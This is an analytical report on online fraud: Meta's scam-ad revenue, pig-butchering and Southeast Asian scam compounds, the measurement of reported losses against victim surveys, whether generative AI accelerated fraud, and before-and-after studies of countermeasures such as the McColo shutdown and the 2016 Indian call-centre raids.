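Complaints cover only frauds that someone noticed and reported. Internal Meta documents, which Reuters described in November and December 2025, give an idea of how much fraudulent advertising Meta's users saw. In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1 percent of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. A narrower category, "higher risk" advertisements with clear signs of fraud, brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta's staff estimated that users saw 15 billion of these higher-risk advertisements a day.

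Those two numbers imply that scammers paid about $1.30 to show an advertisement a thousand times. A thousand bulk emails cost about 8 cents to send in 2008, and a thousand advertising letters at least $250. But very few of the Storm botnet's emails reached an inbox, whereas Meta shows advertisements to people its software predicts will be interested.

The $7 billion is what advertisers paid Meta. Unless the category includes many honest advertisers, victims worldwide probably lost more than that, because fraudsters would not keep buying advertisements that lost them money. The FTC's $2.1 billion for 2025 covers only Americans who complained. In May 2025 Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

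Meta had a financial reason to tolerate some fraudulent advertising, as Western Union did when bucket shops were among its best customers. It banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95 percent certain of fraud. Suspicious advertisers below that level had to pay more to win its ad auctions, which discouraged some of them but earned Meta more from each one that stayed. Some large advertisers could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted advertisers was not supposed to take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of revenue, or about $135 million.

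Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10.1 percent "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He denied that the 0.15 percent was a hard limit. He also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen 58 percent in eighteen months. This fall is weak evidence of improvement, since people may stop reporting when nothing happens. Meta's staff had estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of valid reports about scam messages.

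The best evidence that Meta could reduce these advertisements comes from China. The government blocks Facebook there, but Chinese companies can advertise on it to foreigners, and in 2024 they paid Meta more than $18 billion. Meta estimated that 19 percent of this money came from advertisements for scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9 percent in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and let new Chinese agencies onto its platforms, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16 percent. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure.

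The fall and rebound make it likely that enforcement mattered, although the estimates are Meta's own and some advertisers may have moved to other platforms in the meantime. In May 2025, when Meta's staff proposed closing some of the worst accounts, they predicted that the advertisers would return through other Facebook accounts.

Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz also tested the system. He told agencies he wanted to run banned advertisements, and paid $30 or less to set up each account. His advertisements promised a return of 10 percent a week and reached more than 20,000 people. Dozens responded, and he told them it was a test.

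The articles won a Pulitzer Prize in 2026. Two senators had already asked federal regulators to investigate Meta, and in April 2026 the Consumer Federation of America filed a class action against it. FTC figures from the same month show that people reported losing more money in 2025 to frauds that began on Facebook than to those that began on any other social media platform.

Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025, 6 percent by the end of 2026 and 5.8 percent in 2027. Because its total revenue is growing, income from these sources would fall more slowly than the share. Meta took in $90 billion in the first half of 2025. At that rate, 7.3 percent of its annual revenue would be about $13 billion.

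### From the first message to the blocked withdrawal

Investment scams accounted for $1.1 billion of the $2.1 billion that Americans reported losing through social media in 2025. Romance scams were second at $298 million, but the two often overlap. One example is "pig butchering" (*sha zhu pan* in Chinese), named after fattening a pig for slaughter, in which the offender befriends or courts the victim for months before suggesting an investment.

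In *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, Griffin and Mei describe how the fraud usually unfolds. The victim gets a message that seems to have been sent by mistake, through text, WhatsApp, a dating app or social media. The sender is looking for someone with savings who is lonely or going through a bad time. After weeks or months of friendly conversation, sometimes with hints of romance, the sender mentions having done well from cryptocurrency.

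The victim then opens an account at a well-known exchange, a company that swaps ordinary money for cryptocurrency. The exchange is genuine, and the victim can check that it is. Next, the friend recommends a second trading platform that promises better returns. This platform is fake, and the victim sends the money to an address that belongs to the gang. Its website soon shows a large profit.

At this point the victim can often withdraw a few hundred dollars. The payment suggests that the business is real, as did the small win in the wire con and the vitamins that Gould's customers received. Many victims then send much more, drawing on retirement savings, credit cards or a second mortgage. When they try to withdraw the balance, the platform first demands "taxes", which some also pay. The friend may console the victim afterwards, which can discourage a report to the police. Other swindlers later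 offer to recover the money for a fee, as recovery rooms did in the 1990s.

One American of about sixty, who had taken his pension early as a lump sum, lost his retirement and life savings this way, roughly $465,000. Losses this large are not typical of people who meet a fraudster online. The median loss among Americans was $100,000 in a 2022 survey of 550 victims by the Global Anti-Scam Organization, a support group, but $4,400 in the FTC's data on romance scams for the same year. People who have lost their life savings are probably much more likely to seek out a support group, and the FTC's category also includes simpler frauds, such as requests for emergency money.

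In another version, fraudsters find victims through advertisements. American prosecutors said in March 2025 that advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had led people into WhatsApp groups, where fraudsters in China posing as US investment advisers persuaded them to buy a Chinese company's stock at inflated prices. The FBI seized $214 million. This was an old boiler-room fraud that used advertisements and chat groups instead of cold calls from salesmen.

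### The compounds

Many of the people who write these messages are prisoners. Recruiters advertise well-paid jobs in Southeast Asia, then take the applicants' passports and hold the applicants in guarded buildings. According to The Diplomat's *UN Report Details Massive Scale of Southeast Asia’s ‘Scamdemic’* (2023), these are usually hotels, casinos or apartment blocks, but some gangs have built large compounds. Workers who refuse to take part risk beatings and torture. Griffin and Mei report that the workers' days last twelve hours or more, and that higher-ranking staff are often there by choice.

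The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that gangs were holding at least 120,000 people in compounds in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia. Other estimates for the whole region go up to 500,000. Nobody can take a census of the compounds, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) qualified the Cambodian figure with "if accurate". The range of nationalities is better established. By 2026 investigators had identified people from at least 80 countries and territories there, according to OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*.

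UNODC (2024) found that operators of illegal online casinos had expanded into fraud and cryptocurrency laundering. They already had buildings, computers and ways to move money. Gangs can now also buy many services from specialists, including money laundering, trafficked workers and stolen data. When police raid one area, gangs can move to another. In April 2025, UNODC reported that they were expanding into remote areas with weak law enforcement.

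### How much the compounds take

UNODC estimated that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023. In April 2025 it estimated that the region's scam centres made just under $40 billion a year in profit, Fortune reported. In July 2026 it estimated that losses in 2025 were $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion. RTHK's *Online scam losses at least tripled to US$114b in 2025* (2026) described this as at least three times the 2023 level.

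These estimates do not form a series, because the first and last count victims' losses while the middle one counts gangs' profits. The 2025 range also includes Australia and New Zealand, which the 2023 range did not. Even if both ranges covered the same countries, they would show only that losses rose by a factor of at least 2.4, from the top of the first range to the bottom of the second. The ranges also do not measure the compounds' income, because they leave out American and European victims and may include money taken by other gangs. The United States Institute of Peace estimated that syndicates in Southeast Asia stole $64 billion worldwide, a figure cited in the Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap*.

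Griffin and Mei used payment records instead. A blockchain is a public ledger of every transfer between cryptocurrency addresses, which resemble account numbers without names. The researchers started with 4,512 addresses on Ethereum, one of the main blockchains, that people had linked to pig butchering, mostly in victims' reports. They followed the money through up to five further transfers, or until it reached an exchange.

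Exchanges give each customer their own deposit addresses. If one of these had received more than $100,000, Griffin and Mei assumed that it belonged to the scammers, because they were unlikely to send a victim that much. They found 4,479 such addresses, which had received $31.3 billion. They then added other deposit addresses that had received money from the same senders, assuming that one customer controlled them all. This brought the total to $94.6 billion for 2020 to 2024. The yearly average for 2021 to 2023 was $27.8 billion, compared with $16.9 billion under stricter tracing rules and $33.8 billion under looser ones.

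Two-thirds of the five-year total therefore depends on the assumption about shared ownership. The total also measures transfers rather than thefts, so if a gang moves $1 million from an account at one exchange to an account at another, the method can count it twice. The addresses linked to pig butchering handled more than $8 billion, but only $3.2 billion of that arrived directly from exchanges, and much of the rest was probably the same money being moved again. The total may also include money from the gangs' other crimes. But the method misses addresses that nobody reported and most payments on other blockchains. Griffin owns the company whose tracing tools the study used.

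When the first version of the study appeared, Fortune (2024) presented its total of more than $75 billion as money that the scams had taken, which is not how the study defined it. The $40 billion figure for telemarketing was also repeated without its definition.

Griffin and Mei also calculated a narrower figure that is closer to what victims paid. Working backwards from the scammers' deposit addresses, they counted payments of less than $500,000 that entered the network from five exchanges popular with Western customers. These payments totaled an average of $5.6 billion a year. UNODC happened to give the same figure for American losses to cryptocurrency scams of all kinds in 2023, according to Asia Sentinel's *Transnational Crime Steals Billions in Southeast Asia*. Chainalysis, which sells monitoring services to exchanges, found only $4.6 billion worldwide that year, but it mostly counted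 money sent to addresses already identified as belonging to scammers.

The number of workers offers another rough check. If 220,000 people brought in $27.8 billion a year, each brought in about $126,000. Gould's rooms took in about $4 million a year with up to 30 employees, or about $133,000 each in 1990s dollars. An income in the tens of billions is therefore believable for a workforce of that size, but the number of workers is too uncertain for this check to distinguish $20 billion from $60 billion.

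### Social media, the pandemic, cryptocurrency and forced labour

Fake shops show most clearly what social media contributed by itself. They need only an advertisement and a way to take payment, not cryptocurrency or months of conversation. More than 40 percent of Americans who lost money through social media in 2025 had ordered something they saw in an advertisement. The sums are usually small, with a median of $115 in 2021. Fake shops are probably the main way social media has increased the number of fraud victims, but their effect on total losses is probably much smaller.

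The pandemic sped up the growth in losses but did not start it. Reported losses were $42 million in 2017, according to Wyrich in the Daily Dot, and $134 million in 2019 by the FTC's older counting method (FTC, 2020). In the spring of 2020, reports of undelivered goods rose sharply as people shopped from home, but only about a quarter of them mentioned social media. Losses kept rising through 2025 instead of falling back after the pandemic, as they would have if it had caused only a temporary spike. The pandemic may have left lasting habits, such as buying from unfamiliar websites, but the FTC's data cannot separate their effect from other causes.

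Cryptocurrency made it easier for fraudsters to collect and keep large sums. A victim can send money abroad in minutes, and no bank can reverse the payment. Griffin and Mei put the direct cost of moving the money at 0.33 percent, while official estimates of what money launderers charge range from 4 to 20 percent. Their figure leaves out fees to professional launderers and the cost of converting the proceeds back into ordinary money. Even if a gang's costs fell from 10 percent to 0.33 percent, it would keep only about 11 percent more of what it took, so the speed and finality of the payment probably mattered more.

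Social media investment fraud depended only partly on cryptocurrency. Among people who reported such fraud and said how they paid, 64 percent named cryptocurrency in 2021 and 53 percent in the first half of 2023. Losses through social media rose by half in 2022, when cryptocurrency prices collapsed.

China's September 2021 ban on all cryptocurrency trading may have shifted fraud from Chinese victims to Western ones. Before the ban, most money entered the network that Griffin and Mei traced from exchanges popular in Asia, during Chinese waking hours. By December, more was coming from Western exchanges, during American waking hours. But an exchange is only a rough guide to where a customer lives, and Griffin and Mei may have missed earlier victims because most of the addresses they started from date from 2021 or later.

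The cost of pursuing people who never pay is central to Herley's model, and forced labour reduced it. A gang that pays its workers little or nothing can afford to pursue many more doubtful prospects and spend months on each. But romance scams can also be run without forced labour, as large numbers of young men known as "Yahoo boys" do in Nigeria. Nobody has compared what they earn per victim with what the compounds earn.

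## Loss totals and victim surveys across all channels

Because fraud can move between channels, only totals across all of them can show whether people are losing more money to it. Agencies and banks produce such totals by adding up the losses that victims report to them. In victim surveys, researchers ask a random sample of people whether anyone defrauded them, so they also hear from victims who never reported the fraud.

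Losses reported to IC3 rose almost twentyfold from 2015 to 2025, but no survey repeated over the years has found even a doubling in the overall amount of fraud.

### How agencies and banks count losses

IC3's figures come from complaints filed through a form on its website. Its analysts put each complaint under a single crime type and may adjust the reported loss. Some people complain twice, and the FBI sometimes revises a total later. The FBI's *2016 Internet Crime Report* gave losses "in excess of $1.3 billion" for 2016, but its *2019 Internet Crime Report* gave $1.5 billion for the same year.

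The total covers more than fraud on Americans, since it also includes ransomware, stolen data and losses by businesses. Complaints from outside the United States made up almost $1.6 billion of the 2025 total, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026). Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* puts fraud at $17.7 billion, or 85 percent of that year's losses.

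The FTC's database also includes frauds that didn't involve the internet. People reported losing about $10 billion in 2023 and $12.5 billion in 2024. The 2025 figure was $15.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The reports come directly from the public and from nearly 180 sources, including IC3, so adding the FTC's and IC3's totals would count some losses twice.

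UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, instead adds up the fraud cases its members have confirmed, including both payments that customers were tricked into making and thefts using stolen card or account details. The victim still has to notice the loss, but does not have to report it to a complaints website. The banks recorded losses of about £970 million in 2017, £1.3 billion in 2021 and £1.17 billion in both 2023 and 2024. These totals may miss some cryptocurrency fraud, because a victim can move savings to an account in their own name at an exchange and lose the money from there.

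### Growth before and after generative AI

The figures below come mainly from the FBI's annual reports, including the *2015 Internet Crime Report*, the *2022 Internet Crime Report* and the *2024 IC3 Annual Report*. The 2023 loss is from The American Bazaar (2025), and the 2025 complaint count is from HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

| Year | Complaints to IC3 | Reported loss | Loss per complaint |
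|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 288,012 | $1.07 billion | $3,700 |
| 2016 | 298,728 | $1.5 billion | $5,000 |
| 2017 | 301,580 | $1.4 billion | $4,600 |
| 2018 | 351,937 | $2.7 billion | $7,700 |
| 2019 | 467,361 | $3.5 billion | $7,500 |
| 2020 | 791,790 | $4.2 billion | $5,300 |
| 2021 | 847,376 | $6.9 billion | $8,100 |
| 2022 | 800,944 | $10.3 billion | $12,900 |
| 2023 | 880,418 | $12.5 billion | $14,200 |
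| 2024 | 859,532 | $16.6 billion | $19,400 |
| 2025 | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so 2022 is in effect the last year before generative AI was widely available. Reported losses grew by an average of 38 percent a year from 2015 to 2022 and 27 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. After inflation, the rates are about 34 and 23 percent.

The size of the slowdown depends on which year divides the series. Losses rose by half in 2022, and counting that year in the later period changes the growth rates to 36 percent before and 32 percent after. Starting the series in 2016 or 2018 instead of 2015 leaves the earlier rate at 38 to 40 percent. Growth is no faster after ChatGPT than before it under any of these choices.

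In dollars, however, losses grew faster, rising by about $1.3 billion a year before 2022 and $3.5 billion a year afterwards. If they had kept rising by the earlier dollar amount, they would have reached about $14 billion in 2025, more than $6 billion below the actual figure. If they had kept rising by 38 percent a year, they would have reached $27 billion, about $6 billion above it.

Percentage growth is probably the better baseline, since a gang that makes money can hire more people and buy more advertising. But no business grows by 38 percent a year indefinitely. Growth was likely to slow as the total got larger, so AI could have added to losses even though the growth rate fell.

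### What Americans tell interviewers

*Victimization of Persons by Fraud* (Titus, Heinzelmann and Boyle, 1995) reported one of the first national surveys of fraud against individuals. In November 1991 interviewers telephoned randomly chosen numbers and questioned 1,246 adults. They began with robbery, assault and burglary, to get people thinking about crime. Then they described 21 types of fraud, such as a "free" prize that ended up costing money, and asked whether anyone had ever done or tried each one on them. They also asked about any other type of fraud. When people said yes to any of these questions, the interviewers asked how long ago it had happened.

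In the previous year, 31 percent had faced at least one attempt, and 15 percent said an attempt had succeeded. The most common successful fraud was charging for car or appliance repairs that were unnecessary or never done. Unexpectedly, people over 65 were less likely to be victims than younger adults, and people with some college education were more likely to be victims than those who had not finished high school.

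The FTC surveyed 2,500 adults in 2003, 3,888 in 2005 and 3,638 in a round it dates to 2011, and published a fourth survey for 2017. Its interviewers asked about specific experiences, such as paying a fee for a loan that never came or being billed for something the person had not agreed to buy. The agency then decided which answers amounted to fraud. In 2017, the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the US Justice Department's statistical agency, put questions about fraud to about 51,000 adults already taking part in the national crime survey.

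| Survey | Adults defrauded in the past year |
|---|---|
| Titus and colleagues, 1991 | 15% |
| FTC, 2003 | 11.2% |
| FTC, 2005 | 13.5% |
| FTC, 2011 | 10.8% |
| FTC, 2017 | 15.9% |
| Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2017 | 1.25% |

The two surveys for 2017 differ by a factor of almost thirteen, far too much to be chance. Most of the gap probably comes from what each agency counted. The FTC included people who had bought a weight-loss product that didn't work as promised, and people billed without their agreement. The Bureau of Justice Statistics asked about seven types of fraud, including fake prizes, charities, jobs and investments, and looked for deliberate deception that cost the victim money. Many people who were overcharged or bought a useless product would count in the FTC's survey but not in the Bureau's.

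The setting may also have mattered, because people answering a crime survey may not think to mention a bad purchase. But Titus and colleagues also asked about violent crime first and still found a rate of 15 percent, using a list of frauds that included misleading prices and worthless warranties. This suggests that the list matters more than the setting.

Each agency's figure is comparable only with figures collected in the same way, and neither is the true prevalence of fraud. Comparing the FTC's 2011 figure with the Bureau's for 2017 would wrongly suggest that fraud had almost vanished. Even the FTC's survey rounds are only roughly comparable, because the agency changed its list of frauds as new ones appeared. Those changes may explain some of the rise from 10.8 to 15.9 percent.

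Still, the share was about the same in 1991, before most Americans had email, as in 2017, when most were on social media. Those technologies do not seem to have multiplied the number of Americans who fall victim in a year. But the FTC's published series stops in 2017, when IC3's total was only $1.4 billion, so it does not cover the years when reported losses rose most.

### England and Wales since 2017

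The best series for recent years is the Crime Survey for England and Wales, run by the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Interviewers visit randomly chosen households and ask people aged 16 and over about crimes in the past twelve months. They have asked about fraud since October 2015, and the first comparable figures are for the year to March 2017. The survey leaves out businesses and people in care homes or student halls. ONS says that only 48 percent of those approached now take part, far fewer than in the past, but that this has had little effect on the reliability of the estimates.

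| Survey year | Estimated incidents of fraud |
|---|---|
| To March 2017 | 3.4 million |
| To March 2024 | 3.2 million |
| To March 2025 | 4.2 million |
| To June 2026 | 4.5 million |

The increase since 2017 is 34 percent, or a little under 30 percent per adult. All of it came after the survey for the year to March 2024. That survey's estimate was unusually low compared with the figure of about 3.8 million for the year to March 2019, so the later rise is not clear evidence of an effect of generative AI.

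Of the 4.5 million incidents in the latest survey, 2.8 million were bank and credit account fraud, which usually means that someone used the victim's card or account details. This type accounts for the latest year's increase. In the year to March 2025, nine in ten such incidents involved no contact between offender and victim, according to ONS. Fluent messages and cloned voices can do little in a fraud that involves no contact. But AI may have helped offenders steal some of the details earlier, through phishing messages that victims never connected with the loss.

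The remaining types, such as fake shops, advance fees and false investments, depend more on persuasion. These grew much faster, from 910,000 incidents in the year to March 2017 to 1.7 million in the year to March 2025. ONS's growth rates for the final year imply about 1.35 million incidents in the year to March 2024. So more than half of the increase had happened by that year's survey, which mostly covered events in 2022 and 2023. The number then rose by roughly a quarter in a year, and was still about 1.7 million in the latest survey.

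That jump is the best evidence in these surveys that persuasion fraud rose after generative AI arrived. But it is a single change between two estimates, each with sampling error, and the growth did not continue.

### One answer worth $9.7 billion

Surveys are much better at counting victims than at estimating their losses. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley explained why in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011). If researchers question 1,000 people to represent a population of 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Exaggerations do not cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. In its 2006 identity theft survey, the FTC discarded two people's answers that would have added about $37 billion to its estimate.

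A false answer distorts a count of victims less than it distorts a loss total. The person who claims a $50,000 loss counts as only one victim, so if the claim is false, it changes the prevalence estimate by a tenth of a percentage point.

In the 1991 survey, one respondent's answer made up about a quarter of the estimated total. Titus and colleagues estimated that Americans lost $40 billion a year to personal fraud, the figure that may later have become attached to telemarketing. They multiplied an average loss of $216 per respondent by the adult population of 185 million. They also listed every loss of $1,000 or more, the largest of which was $65,000 in an investment fraud. Since each respondent stood for about 149,000 adults, that loss alone contributed about $9.7 billion.

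The next largest loss was $50,000. These two answers together made up more than 40 percent of the estimate, which would have been about $23 billion without them. The 32 losses of $1,000 or more made up around 90 percent.

The researchers did not think people with very high losses were overrepresented in their sample, and they may have been right. But another sample of the same size could easily have included nobody who had lost $50,000, or four such people. The estimate would have been tens of billions of dollars lower or higher, even if the amount of fraud had been the same.

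A larger sample helps, but it still includes few people with large losses. In England and Wales, ONS found that 70 percent of incidents with a loss cost the victim less than £250, and 1 percent cost £10,000 or more. That 1 percent is about 30,000 incidents a year, with losses of at least £300 million. The 2.1 million incidents under £250 would have to average more than £140 each to match that total. Yet a sample of 30,000 adults would include only about 18 people who lost £10,000 or more, too few to show reliably whether large losses are becoming more common.

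Complaint totals avoid this problem because they aren't scaled up to the whole population, so a $65,000 complaint adds $65,000 rather than $9.7 billion. But they leave out most victims, who never complain.

### How many victims complain

Keith Anderson, an economist who ran the FTC's surveys, found that only 4.8 percent of victims had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles complaints about companies. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that 14 percent of victims had told the police. In England and Wales, the public made 348,944 fraud reports to the national reporting service in the year to June 2026, about 8 percent of the number of incidents ONS estimated from its survey.

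The FBI's report for 2015 estimated that 15 percent of fraud victims report the crime to law enforcement. That figure may misstate a finding from 1991. Titus and colleagues found that 15 percent of incidents, including failed attempts, were reported, but some of those reports went to consumer agencies. Only 62 percent went to law enforcement, so about 9 percent of incidents reached the police or a similar body.

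Some organisations use such rates to estimate the total loss. According to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026), the FTC estimated that Americans lost $196 billion in 2024, after adjusting for under-reporting with reporting rates of 2 to 6.7 percent. People reported $12.5 billion, about 6.4 percent of that estimate, so the FTC must have applied a rate close to 6.7 percent to nearly all of the estimated losses.

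That is a risky assumption, because a small number of people with large losses account for most of the money. Someone who has lost a retirement fund has much more reason to complain than someone who has lost $40 on a fake pair of shoes. Suppose $10 billion of the $12.5 billion came from people with large losses. If half of those people complained, and 6.4 percent of everyone else did, the total would be about $59 billion instead of $196 billion. Nobody has measured the reporting rate for very large losses well, because so few survey respondents have had one.

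beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026) gives the Consumer Federation of America's estimate for 2025 as $148.2 billion. This is 7.1 times IC3's total, the multiple that results from assuming that victims report 14 percent of losses. The federation's figure for cryptocurrency, $80.7 billion, is also 7.1 times the reported amount. Because the federation multiplies everything by the same number, the 26 percent annual growth it finds in losses is the same as the growth in losses reported to IC3.

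The 2017 figures give a rough check on these multipliers. The Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated from a survey that victims lost $3.2 billion in a year. IC3 received reports of $1.4 billion in losses in 2017, or about $0.7 billion without business email compromise, which mostly hits companies. If the $3.2 billion and $0.7 billion figures were both right, people reported almost a quarter of their losses to IC3 alone. The survey probably missed some of the largest losses and used a narrow definition of fraud, so the true share was likely lower. Still, the comparison suggests that victims report a larger share of the money lost than of the incidents.

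### Why losses rose so much faster than the number of victims

Part of the contradiction comes from comparing different countries. The loss totals that rose steeply are American, while the only regular survey covering the same years is from England and Wales. British figures for losses and victims rose by roughly similar proportions. Bank losses rose by about a fifth between 2017 and 2024, which is less than inflation, and surveyed incidents rose by about a quarter between the survey years ending March 2017 and March 2025. The number of victims may have risen more in the United States, where no regular survey measured it.

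But American losses could also have multiplied without many more victims. In 2015, 127,145 people reported a loss to IC3, and the average loss was $8,400. In 2024, the FBI counted 256,256 complaints with an actual loss, about twice as many, and the average was about $65,000, almost eight times as high.

The extra 129,000 complaints are equal to about 0.05 percent of the number of American adults. Even if ten times as many people had become victims without telling IC3, prevalence would have risen by only half a percentage point. A survey of 4,000 people could not reliably detect a rise that small. Losses could therefore have risen steeply while survey results stayed nearly flat, provided that the growth was in large losses.

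Large losses made up most of the money reported lost even at the start of the period. The FBI reported that in 2014, among complaints with a loss, the median loss was $530 and the average was $6,472. In 2015, 1,648 losses of more than $100,000 made up 57 percent of the total losses reported to IC3. The Spokesman-Review reports that an FTC official attributed the recent growth in that agency's total to a sharp increase in losses of $100,000 or more.

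The FTC's data for 2024 fit this pattern less well. The number of fraud reports stayed at about 2.6 million, but the share of people who said they had lost money rose from 27 percent in 2023 to 38 percent. Roughly 1 million people reported a loss, up from 700,000, and the average loss fell by about a tenth. Such a large jump in one year may partly reflect changes in which organisations sent reports and what they recorded.

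Complaints to IC3 rose by 69 percent in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Phishing accounted for about two-fifths of the increase, according to the FBI's figures. Because reported losses from phishing are small, it raised the number of complaints much more than the losses, and the average loss per complaint fell that year.

After inflation, losses reported to IC3 rose about fourteenfold from 2015 to 2025. Better reporting may well explain a doubling, but it cannot explain the whole rise unless victims reported only a tiny share of their losses in 2015. If they reported 10 percent that year, even reporting every loss in 2025 would explain only a tenfold rise.

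**Inflation.** American prices rose by about 36 percent over the decade. That accounts for only a small part of a twentyfold increase.

People reported losing about $9 million in virtual currency in 2015 and $11.3 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. That rise accounts for more than half of the increase in IC3's total. Losses that did not involve cryptocurrency also rose, from $1.06 billion to about $9.6 billion. Some of the cryptocurrency losses would probably have happened anyway, by bank transfer.

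The FBI reports that losses from investment fraud, which overlaps heavily with cryptocurrency, grew from $119 million in 2015 to $8.6 billion in 2025. The losses it recorded from tech-support scams grew just as fast, from $54 million in 2019 to $2.1 billion in 2025.

**Changed definitions.** Revisions and new categories affect individual years. A revision raised the 2016 total by about 15 percent, and the FBI's report for 2015 lists the loss from business email compromise as $263 million in one place and $246 million in another. Differences of this size matter when comparing neighbouring years but not over the whole decade. Changes in recording can also have a large effect. In Britain, the number of fraud reports that UK Finance passed to the national reporting service rose by 79 percent in the year to June 2026, mainly because the service was working more closely with banks, according to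 ONS.

**Older victims.** People over 60 accounted for 26 percent of the losses reported to IC3 in 2015 and 37 percent in 2025. Their losses rose by about 60 percent in 2025, to $7.7 billion (AARP, 2026). Since older people tend to have more savings, a shift towards them would raise losses without raising the number of victims. But giving one's age is optional, and people who didn't give theirs reported about $5 billion of losses in 2024. Some of the rise could therefore come from more older victims giving their age. Older victims may also be more likely to complain, as they were in the 1991 survey.

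Reported fraud losses grew in 2025 because more people complained, whereas larger average losses had driven most of the increase in earlier years. Fraud complaints to IC3 rose by 36 percent, from 333,981 to about 453,000, while fraud losses rose by 29 percent, so the average loss fell slightly. Complaints about investment fraud rose by 52 percent, to 72,984, and losses from it by 32 percent. The complaint data do not show whether there were more victims or only more reports, and the United States has no survey for 2025 comparable with the earlier ones.

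## Before-and-after studies of countermeasures

If a countermeasure has a known starting date, one can compare the same fraud before and after it, which is a narrower comparison than national loss totals allow. This comparison can still mislead, because authorities tend to act when a fraud is at its worst, and the fraud might have fallen anyway.

Four checks help to tell a lasting shift from a spike, or from the temporary dip that a countermeasure can cause:

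1. Does the change survive adjustment for the number of users, inflation and reporting?
2. Does it persist after the event that triggered it has ended?
3. Does the fraud reappear elsewhere (displacement)?
4. Do independent series show the same change?

### The McColo shutdown

McColo, a web-hosting company in California, housed the servers that several criminal groups used to control their botnets. On 11 November 2008, the companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off after the reporter Brian Krebs showed them evidence of this. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) attributes more than 75 percent of the world's spam to these botnets.

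The anti-spam organisation Spamhaus saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60 percent as soon as McColo was shut down. Other reported falls ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus thought the lowest figures probably came from companies that counted spam only after their blocklists had turned away mail from known infected computers. Richard Clayton, a Cambridge researcher, found a similar pattern at one internet provider (*How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Light Blue Touchpaper, 2009). The provider had discarded 900,000 emails on some days before the shutdown because the addresses did not exist, and it discarded about 50,000 a day afterwards. Its blocklist also caught a smaller share of the remaining spam. The shutdown had mostly removed spam that was easy to block, so people's inboxes improved less than the totals suggest.

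Two weeks later, spam was already recovering. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008) cites estimates from two security companies: IronPort put spam at less than half its old level, and MessageLabs put it at about two-thirds. eWeek reported that MessageLabs dated the full recovery to February 2009 and Google to the second half of March. If spam fell by 60 percent and then recovered steadily over four months, the shutdown prevented about a tenth of a year's spam.

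Growth in email use hardly matters over so short a period, and the different series all show the fall and the recovery, though they differ on the size of each. The shutdown fails the other two checks, because the botnets' operators found other hosts. Google's staff also thought that spammers were rebuilding in ways that would make another such shutdown less effective. Nobody measured whether fewer people lost money to fraud in the meantime.

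### The 2016 call-centre raids

From 2013, callers posing as the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, threatened Americans with jail or deportation unless they paid at once by wire transfer or prepaid card. In early October 2016, Indian police raided call centres near Mumbai. They detained 772 people and formally arrested 70, according to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes. On 27 October, the US Justice Department unsealed charges against 56 people, most of them in the United States and India, after a three-year investigation by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA, 2017).

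The calls dropped off immediately. The Better Business Bureau usually received about 200 reports of tax scams a week, but only 11 in the week after the raids. In Indiana, complaints to the attorney general about IRS impostors fell from nearly 500 in September to 67 in October, according to the City-County Observer's *Telemarketing Complaints plummet following IRS imposter scam raid* (2016).

TIGTA's running totals cover a longer period. Early in 2016 it had counted nearly 900,000 contacts since October 2013. Soon after the October indictment the total was more than 1.8 million, so people had been reporting roughly 90,000 calls a month that year. By January 2020 it had reached 2.5 million, or about 18,000 a month since the indictment. Some people may have stopped reporting a well-known scam, but that is unlikely to explain a fall of 80 percent, especially one that began within days of the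 raids.

The fall in this fraud therefore lasted at least three years, much longer than the fall in spam after McColo. The fraud did not stop entirely, because other groups kept calling. In September 2018, prosecutors in Georgia charged 15 people and five Indian call centres with running the same fraud until May of that year, according to TIGTA.

The raids look less effective once displacement is considered. Callers began claiming to be from the Social Security Administration, the US pensions agency, and made much the same threats. In the year to March 2019, Americans made about 76,000 reports of these calls to the FTC and reported losing $19 million, more than the $17 million they had reported losing to the tax version in its worst year. Nobody has shown that the same gangs were responsible, but the new story needed no new skills or equipment. The raids probably reduced impostor calls for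 a year or more, without lastingly reducing what Americans lost to them.

### Closing the spammers' merchant accounts

Three banks were found to handle most payments for goods advertised by spam, which suggested that stopping the payments might be easier than stopping the messages. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules for banks that served online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeits. Manufacturers also began placing test orders for fakes of their own products to identify the banks that took the payments. They could then complain to the card company, which could fine the bank.

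McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, measured the results. Over two years they tried to place 676 orders with 40 sales organisations, 25 of which sold medicines and 15 counterfeit software. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account named in a complaint disappeared within 30 days. Sellers also dropped accounts for other reasons, so the researchers compared what happened next:

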